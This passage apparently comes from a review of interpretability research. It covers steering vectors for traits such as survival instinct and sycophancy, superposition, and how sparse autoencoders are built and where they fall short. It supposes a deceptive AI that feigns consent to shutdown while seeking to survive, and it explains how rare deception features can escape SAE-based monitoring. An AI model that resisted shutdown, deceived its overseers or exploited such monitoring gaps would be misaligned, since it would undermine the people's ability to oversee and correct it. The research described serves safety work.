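By October 2023 this kind of work had a name, representation engineering. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying high-level concepts directly instead of building up from neurons and circuits. They presented this as a way to make progress on honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the approach into two steps. In the first, called reading, researchers give a model contrasting inputs and look for a consistent difference in its activations. In the second, called control, they change the activations to alter what the model does.

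That December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for seven behaviours, including survival instinct, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction). A single pair of prompts differs in many accidental ways, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs. One of their questions asks the model whether it consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same options, but one ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The vector is the average difference at that letter:

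vector = average of (activations at the trait's letter − activations at the opposite letter)

They added this vector at every token position after the user's prompt and tested it on 50 new questions for each behaviour. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
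|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding most of the vectors increased the targeted behavior and subtracting them reduced it, although adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy. The vectors also added to the effect of instructions. Telling the model to be corrigible raised its corrigibility score to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

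The model also wrote open-ended answers, which GPT-4 scored out of 10 for each behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the corrigibility vector raised the corrigibility score from 2.8 to 4.7, but the refusal vector had almost no effect. Finetuning, or further training on examples, often had a larger effect than steering. Finetuning against survival instinct lowered the survival-instinct score from 4.75 to 0, while subtracting the vector lowered it only to 4.28. But steering towards sycophancy made the open-ended answers more sycophantic, whereas finetuning on sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions did not.

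These results made it seem possible to edit a model's dispositions, and perhaps its goals. The vectors had names such as "survival instinct" and took less than five minutes to make. They came from answer letters in a multiple-choice test, yet they also changed the model's free text. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version, which suggests that the model already represented these traits before chat training.

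### How reliable the vectors are

A steering vector's average effect can hide failures. Suppose a vector moves 60 out of 100 answers 2 units towards a trait and the other 40 answers 1 unit away from it. The average change is +0.8, which looks like success even though the vector backfired on 40 percent of the questions.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in 40 datasets. They applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to a Llama 2 model and a Qwen model. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the opposite answer from its score for the answer with the trait. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope meant the vector worked as intended on that question.

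For every behaviour, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on some questions. For several behaviours, this happened on almost half of the questions, and for others the vector had little effect overall.

Part of the problem was that some vectors depended on the format of the answers. The researchers had balanced their data so that A and B stood for the trait equally often, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when the matching answer was A. In some datasets, the letters and the words "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation between questions.

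Vectors that worked well usually kept working when Tan and colleagues changed the instructions. The rank correlation between a vector's strength before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the vectors' ranking stayed the same. But vectors tended to carry over less well when the new instructions had already changed the model's normal behaviour. This is a drawback for safety, because developers would most want to steer a model towards things it does not normally do.

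The same traits tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that success depends more on the trait and the data than on the model. A 2026 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of this kind to investigate why. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were easy to separate. Researchers can check both conditions before steering.

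The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall and tended to struggle with the same traits. Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to make difficult traits easy to steer. It is also harder to claim that any one of these vectors is the model's own representation of the trait. Most steering work still relies on handwritten contrasts, and according to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), earlier research found that these can capture shortcuts instead of the mechanism researchers intend.

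### Effects on general ability

A steering vector is of little use if it makes the model much less capable. The wedding vector barely affected how well GPT-2-XL answered factual questions, but Turner and colleagues did not examine its effect on reasoning.

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects, and gave the model two possible answers to each. The 13-billion-parameter model assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they described as no significant effect.

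That description is a little generous, because guessing would score 0.50 and the model beat that by only 0.13. Subtracting the hallucination vector cut that lead to 0.07, and subtracting the sycophancy vector cut it to 0.08. Both are edits a developer would want to make. Stronger steering also made the text visibly worse, so the researchers limited its strength.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reduced the manual work needed to find such vectors, which they called persona vectors. They give a language model the name and a short description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and it writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that do not.

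Researchers found that when further training changed a model's character, its activations had usually shifted along the vector for the trait that changed. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but also lowered the model's general ability. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did less to build it into the weights.

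### Topics, dispositions and goals

Researchers and readers often treated three claims about steering as one. The weakest is that a vector can change a text's topic or style. The evidence for this is strong. The wedding vector worked in more than nine out of ten continuations, and the researchers could measure its effect by counting words.

A stronger claim is that a vector can change a model's tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. The results support this on average for some traits, mostly in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they do not show that a developer could rely on a vector in each case. For example, a vector that made a model more honest in 70 percent of conversations but less honest in the rest would not be a safety measure. Prompting is also a strong alternative. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting steered models better than any of the activation-based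 methods tested.

The strongest claim, and the one retargeting requires, is that a vector can change a goal the model pursues over many steps. None of these experiments tested it, because they measured only the next token, the choice between two letters, or a single piece of text. Testing it would take a long task in which the model had to plan and work around obstacles.

Turner's team came closest when they tried to give GPT-2-XL a rule. They made a vector from a sentence about always saying a special phrase after the word "goose", and added it to a passage about geese in New York. The model produced gibberish and didn't follow the rule. GPT-2-XL was a weak model even in 2023, so this is weak evidence about how a better one would behave, but the vectors that worked only had to make some kinds of words or answers more likely.

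The survival-instinct vector shows how a disposition can differ from a goal. Adding it made Llama 2 more likely to choose answers in which an AI resists being shut down. But a deceptive system whose goal was to survive might agree to a shutdown while looking for a way to avoid it, and a vector that pushes every answer towards open resistance would make that deception harder. To show that steering had changed a goal, researchers would need a task in which pursuing the goal sometimes means acting against the disposition.

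Steering can still help researchers test models without changing their goals. Panickssery and colleagues suggested using vectors to provoke bad behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out. A vector that only works sometimes could be useful for this, because a single failure can reveal a problem. Anthropic later used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release.

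## Sparse autoencoders and the demonstrations at scale

To make a steering vector, researchers have to choose a trait in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal cannot do. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract thousands or millions of directions from a model's activations without anyone naming them first. They also seemed to overcome superposition, which had stopped researchers from reading networks neuron by neuron. Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team was focusing on superposition because its larger hopes for the field depended on solving it. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on large models, and optimism about interpretability was at its height.

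### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, by means of overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the network needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The next layer recovers a feature by taking the activation's value along that feature's direction and replacing any negative value with zero. Each direction has a value of −0.5 along any other.

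| Active at strength 1 | Activation | Values along A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are active they cancel out.

Superposition reduces error when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because they then seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the network represented A and B at right angles and left out C, its average squared error would be 0.01. With three overlapping directions, the error would be about 0.00015, or 66 times smaller. But if each feature were active half the time, overlapping would give an error of 0.56, compared with 0.50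 for leaving out C.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained small networks to squeeze many inputs through a narrow layer and recover them:

h = Wx, y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, h is the shorter list in the narrow layer, and y is the attempt to recover x. The columns of W are the features' directions, and the networks learned both W and the constants b. The overlaps between features are the entries of the matrix WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix. A network can also overlap some features and drop others, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls partial representation.

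The networks learned superposition on their own when the inputs were sparse. The researchers could check this directly because they had chosen the features. They expected real networks to show superposition too, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons it produces. They were much less sure that real networks would share the toy models' neat geometry or learn in the same way.

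### How a sparse autoencoder works

Olah and his colleagues had hoped to train networks without polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported that they had tried this at Anthropic and given up. They gave the example of a model with one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though this model has no superposition.

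They turned instead to separating the features after training. This is difficult because different combinations of features can produce the same activation. In the two-dimensional example, (0.5, 0.87) could mean that A and B are each active at strength 1, or that A and B are each at strength 2 and C is at strength 1, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. But if features are sparse, the explanation with fewer active features is more likely to be right.

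An SAE is a small network that looks for such explanations. Researchers train it on activations they have recorded from a language model, which they leave unchanged:

1. The encoder calculates a strength for each latent, or dictionary entry, from the activation x: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
2. The decoder adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild the activation: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
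3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss with two parts: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The penalty also includes the length of each latent's direction, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to avoid the penalty without using fewer latents.

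Researchers have to choose λ and the number of latents. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active at once, which makes each activation easier to interpret but its reconstruction less accurate. A dictionary with more latents can include rarer and more specific concepts, but it takes more computing power to train and more work to examine.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active at strength 1 and λ is 0.2. If the SAE gives it strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9. This problem motivated some of the main variants:

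- A k-sparse, or TopK, SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation.
- A gated SAE uses separate calculations for whether a latent is active and how strong it is.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold.
- An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation.
- A transcoder takes the input to a neuron layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output.

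### Four thousand latents in a small model

Bricken and colleagues began with a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they called roughly the simplest language model they did not understand. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations, and focused on one with 4,096.

One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the training text, but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Even the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second model from a different random start, and an SAE on that model learned a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of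 the first latent.

They admitted that they had picked this and a few other latents because they were easy to analyse, so they also tested a random sample of 162 latents and neurons. One of the researchers scored them without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one when people see just its strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The test was limited by its small sample and the lack of an independent scorer.

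A larger automated test supported his conclusion. Anthropic's model Claude read examples of text that activated a latent or neuron and wrote an explanation. Using only that explanation, it then picked out the words that the latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

An SAE might find patterns in any activations that come from text, whether or not the network has learned anything. To test this, the team shuffled the network's weights and trained another SAE. Many of the new latents responded to a single word, and the team could make little sense of most of the others. This is good evidence that the original latents reflected something the network had learned.

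Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently used the same approach on models with several layers, and their manuscript was circulating before Anthropic's paper came out. Bricken and colleagues found this reassuring, because a one-layer model is an unusually easy case. Its neurons affect the output almost directly, with no later layers in between.

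### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was still unclear whether the method would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Approximate number left | Latents for San Francisco |
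|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The best-known latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also made a version of the model called Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

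Other latents were more abstract. One responded to many kinds of mistakes in code across three programming languages, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug.

These edits show that the latents can affect the model's behaviour in ways that fit their labels. But setting a latent to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, so the result is weak evidence of what the latent usually does. Templeton and colleagues also tried removing latents at their normal strengths. They gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked how he feels. The two latents that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for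 wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

To measure how well the labels fitted, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents from 0 to 3. It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the labels and weaker ones as less consistent. They had chosen these four latents because they were easy to interpret. In a separate test, 100 random latents were clearly more interpretable than 100 random neurons.

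The latents that attracted the most interest for safety had labels such as deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and biological weapons. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had, although the word was still in the conversation. Just before this answer, a latent for internal conflict was active. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and said that it could not forget. They had not thought to look for internal conflict beforehand, so the SAE had helped them find a useful place to intervene. But this was a single prompt, and they already knew that the model's original answer was false.

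Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to overinterpret such latents. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal, and representing lies is different from telling them. When they asked the model about itself, the most active latents included one for ghosts and souls and one for AI that threatens humanity. They pointed out that a model might use a latent about harmful AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless. They were more interested in when these latents become active than in their existence.

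The Anthropic team also compared the latents with steering vectors made from the same few examples it had used to find the latents. Most of these vectors failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where editing the latent worked. This was a weak test of steering vectors, since Panickssery and colleagues had used hundreds of examples for each one. The team accepted that the latents' advantage might not matter in practice.

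In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI presented a 16-million-latent SAE trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They used the k-sparse design, which let them set the number of active latents directly, and reported that few latents were permanently inactive even at this size. They judged the latents by whether the SAE had recovered features they expected to find, whether people could explain when a latent was active, and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's outputs. They cautioned that language models learn so many concepts that an SAE would have to be very large to recover them all.

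In July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Anyone could download the models and the SAEs, so researchers outside the large companies could test the method without paying to train their own.

### "Engineering rather than science"

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the public announcement of the October 2023 results, contains the best-known statement of this optimism. The company wrote that it felt for the first time that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". It hoped the method would eventually let people monitor and steer models from the inside. Olah, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, was the paper's corresponding author.

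The claim was bold for a team that had decomposed one layer of a very small model, but the results from Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to support it. Training loss fell along a smooth curve as Templeton and colleagues used more computing power, and they could predict good settings for a large SAE from smaller ones, which made scaling the kind of problem engineers are good at.

However, the same paper described some of its limitations as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research". One was that models may spread a feature across several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it. Another was that nobody had a principled way to tell whether a dictionary was good. The researchers thought they might have found fewer than a hundredth of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the methods then available, finding all of them would have taken far more computing power than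 it took to train the model. Seven months after the announcement, the team was again describing scientific problems as well as engineering ones.

Anthropic's leadership remained optimistic for longer. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent progress had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He imagined an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reliably diagnose lying, power-seeking and other problems in very advanced models. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His optimism also drew on newer work that traced how latents influence one another, and on an exercise in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw.

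Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about that many latents, but only around 12 million of them were active in the researchers' sample. He acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and he worried that AI was advancing too fast for interpretability to catch up.

### What researchers optimised

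Researchers mostly trained SAEs to improve two measures: how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few active latents they needed. A new variant counted as progress if it rebuilt activations better with the same number of active latents. Researchers also tracked how many latents were never active, how well an AI's explanations predicted the latents' activity, and how much of the model's performance survived when the SAE's output replaced the original activations. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary preserved 79 percent of the neuron layer's contribution, and their largest preserved 94.5 percent. They advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt", because further gains are likely to require more and more latents.

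These measures are convenient, but better scores do not guarantee a better dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their measurements but made the latents harder to interpret, and they did not know why.

The two-dimensional example suggests one way this can happen. When A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with the correct three directions needs two latents to rebuild it, for a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE has a spare latent that points in exactly this direction, that latent alone can rebuild the activation, for a penalty of λ. The loss is therefore lower with a latent for "A and B together", even though the network represents A and B separately. If A meant "the user is asking about medicine" and B meant "the answer is false",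 someone who watched only the latent for B would miss false answers about medicine.

Averages also hide rare features, which may be the most important for safety. If a model's feature for deceiving its overseers is active on one token in ten million, an SAE with no latent for it will score almost exactly as well as one that has it. Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionaries tended to include a concept only if it was common enough in the training text. They estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working latents to find a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

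High interpretability scores can mislead for another reason. Most measure whether a concept is present when its latent is active, but someone monitoring a model also needs to know whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. A latent that is active only on deceptive text is accurately labeled as a deception latent, but it may still miss most of the deception. Templeton and colleagues said they found this second property harder to measure and left it mostly to future work.

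Gao and colleagues' tests came closer to measuring usefulness because they checked for specific features and for effects on the model's output. An auditor would also want to know whether an SAE detects deception more reliably than a linear probe, which takes much less compute to train, but none of these scores measure that.

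## How complete the explanations are

An explanation can pass a practical test and still leave out most of a model. From 2024 to 2026, several research groups instead measured how much their explanations captured, first for the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn and then for whole computations. Their results matter most for verification, which has to cover the whole network.

### What a reconstruction leaves out

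An SAE's reconstruction error is the part of an activation it fails to reproduce. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B and about 131,000 on Meta's Llama 3 8B. With around 160 latents active per token, the SAEs left 11 to 20 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

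Variance is a crude measure, because later layers may ignore a large part of an activation and depend heavily on a small one. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation and see how much worse the model predicts text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, express the cost as a fraction:

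cost = (loss with the reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activation and to 10 when zeros replace it. The reconstruction makes perplexity 22 percent higher, which is a large drop in performance for a language model. Yet the increase in loss is only 2.5 percent (0.2/8) of the increase caused by zeros, which makes the SAE seem to preserve 97.5 percent of the model's performance. The 2.5 percent looks small because a model with a layer of zeros is almost useless. It also covers only one layer, and an explanation of the whole model would have to replace them all.

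### Latents with gaps

Larger dictionaries often divide a concept among several latents, as Anthropic's did with San Francisco. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". This kind of split does little harm, because anyone looking for words that start with L can find both latents and combine them.

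They also found a more troublesome pattern, which they named absorption. One latent in a small SAE seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could identify its first letter from the same activations. Another latent, which responded to forms of "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it supplied about as much of that information. Removing this latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but removing it had no significant effect when the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

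This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Both features are active on the word "short", so a dictionary with one latent for each has a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, with the "starts with S" latent off, for a penalty of √2λ (about 1.41λ). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly with the same number of latents, so training favours the second, despite the gap in its "starts with S" latent.

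Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could be active only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. They then tested hundreds of SAEs on a language model and found absorption in every one. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

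A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap. An auditor could catch the missing cases by also monitoring the latent that had absorbed them, but would have to know to look for that latent.

### Different seeds and untrained networks

If SAEs uncover the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make the directions as similar as possible, then counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

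By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 percent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so an auditor who examines only one SAE will miss meaningful latents that another training run would have produced. Larger SAEs shared a smaller percentage of their latents, and TopK SAEs shared a smaller percentage than older SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty.

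Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations rather than giving a complete list of its features. This is a setback for enumerative safety, which depends on such a list. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found again in a second model may have been one of the stable latents.

The disagreement looks less serious in a larger study of a smaller model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75 percent of the others, but the researchers compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most latents turned up in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group turned up in almost none. These unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them damaged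 the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable latents from different SAEs also lay in much the same part of the activation space, so the SAEs seem to describe the same space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents that reappeared most often and used them to build more stable SAEs, which explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because the unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a method that keeps only reproducible latents may therefore drop rare features.

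Researchers have also tested whether SAEs appear to find meaning in networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the results, and used a language model to explain the latents and score the explanations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was larger in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random weights in their one-layer model.

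Even in a random network, each word of real text produces its own pattern of activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "river", and the explanation "responds to the word river" will score very well. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, they stayed tied to one or a few words. The SAEs on trained models had therefore picked up something the models had learned, but the usual scores did not measure it.

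### Known features and random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on data whose true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. To make recovery easier, they gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

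In the more realistic version, some features were active about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

In this set-up, an SAE can explain much of the activity while finding few of the features. The researchers spread the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9 percent account for about 59 percent of all the activity. An SAE that learns those features well and fits the rest with whatever mixtures reduce the error will get a respectable score.

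Frequency is not the only problem, because the same three designs recovered almost nothing in an easier version where all the features were equally common. They explained about 67 percent of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 features. Another design, TopK, found 99.9 percent, so the data did contain enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the other designs had more freedom to settle on a wrong solution. The features in these tests were independent, unlike those in real models, and the researchers argue that real ones would be harder to recover.

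Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three deliberately weakened versions. In the first, they fixed the latents' directions at random values drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. In the second, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each latent, at random values.

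The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs. The probing column shows how accurately a classifier could detect a concept from a single latent, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing column shows how well the researchers could change one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
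|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start. Korznikov and colleagues wrote that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but this is too strong, because no single baseline matched them on every test. The summary compares the trained SAEs with the best baseline for each test. When they repeated the experiments with three seeds across two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

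The most successful baseline was also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still change each latent substantially. The researchers also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. These results still support their main point that a mostly random dictionary can get scores that many researchers would have taken as evidence of real features.

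Other work confirms that reconstruction separates trained dictionaries from random ones. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the fixed-direction baseline to numerical summaries of satellite data. On one dataset, trained SAEs with 16 active latents left 8.4 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 47 percent for the baseline. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that trained SAEs on a vision model also beat random ones while using fewer latents. However, the synthetic tests show that good reconstruction can come from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

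### Nested dictionaries and better benchmarks

The best-known attempt to fix absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The method trains several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing the one before. For example, the first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as might the first 4,000, and so on.

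Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 1,000 and the "short" latent comes later. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation for "short" without the "short" latent. The reconstruction is less accurate if the "starts with S" latent stays off, so training favors keeping it on. General latents should therefore have fewer gaps, and later ones can add detail.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that Matryoshka SAEs get the best or nearly the best results on several benchmarks, including one for removing spurious correlations, but notes that different training runs may still learn different features. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs recovered somewhat more features of medium frequency than other designs, but they missed some of the most common features and recovered no more than 9 percent overall.

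The benchmarks are also in doubt. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the standard suite of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, including the test for removing spurious correlations. At some settings, scores on both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also trained four similar Matryoshka designs from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. A researcher who ran most of the other tests once would be choosing the best design largely by chance. Some of the progress reported for new SAE designs may therefore be noise, and real improvements may have gone unnoticed.

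### Tracing one answer through a model

Even a perfect dictionary would list only what a model represents at one layer, not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Transcoders come closer to showing this process because they imitate the computation a neuron layer performs. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. In 2025, Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to study its production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing attribution graphs that show how latents contribute to a particular answer.

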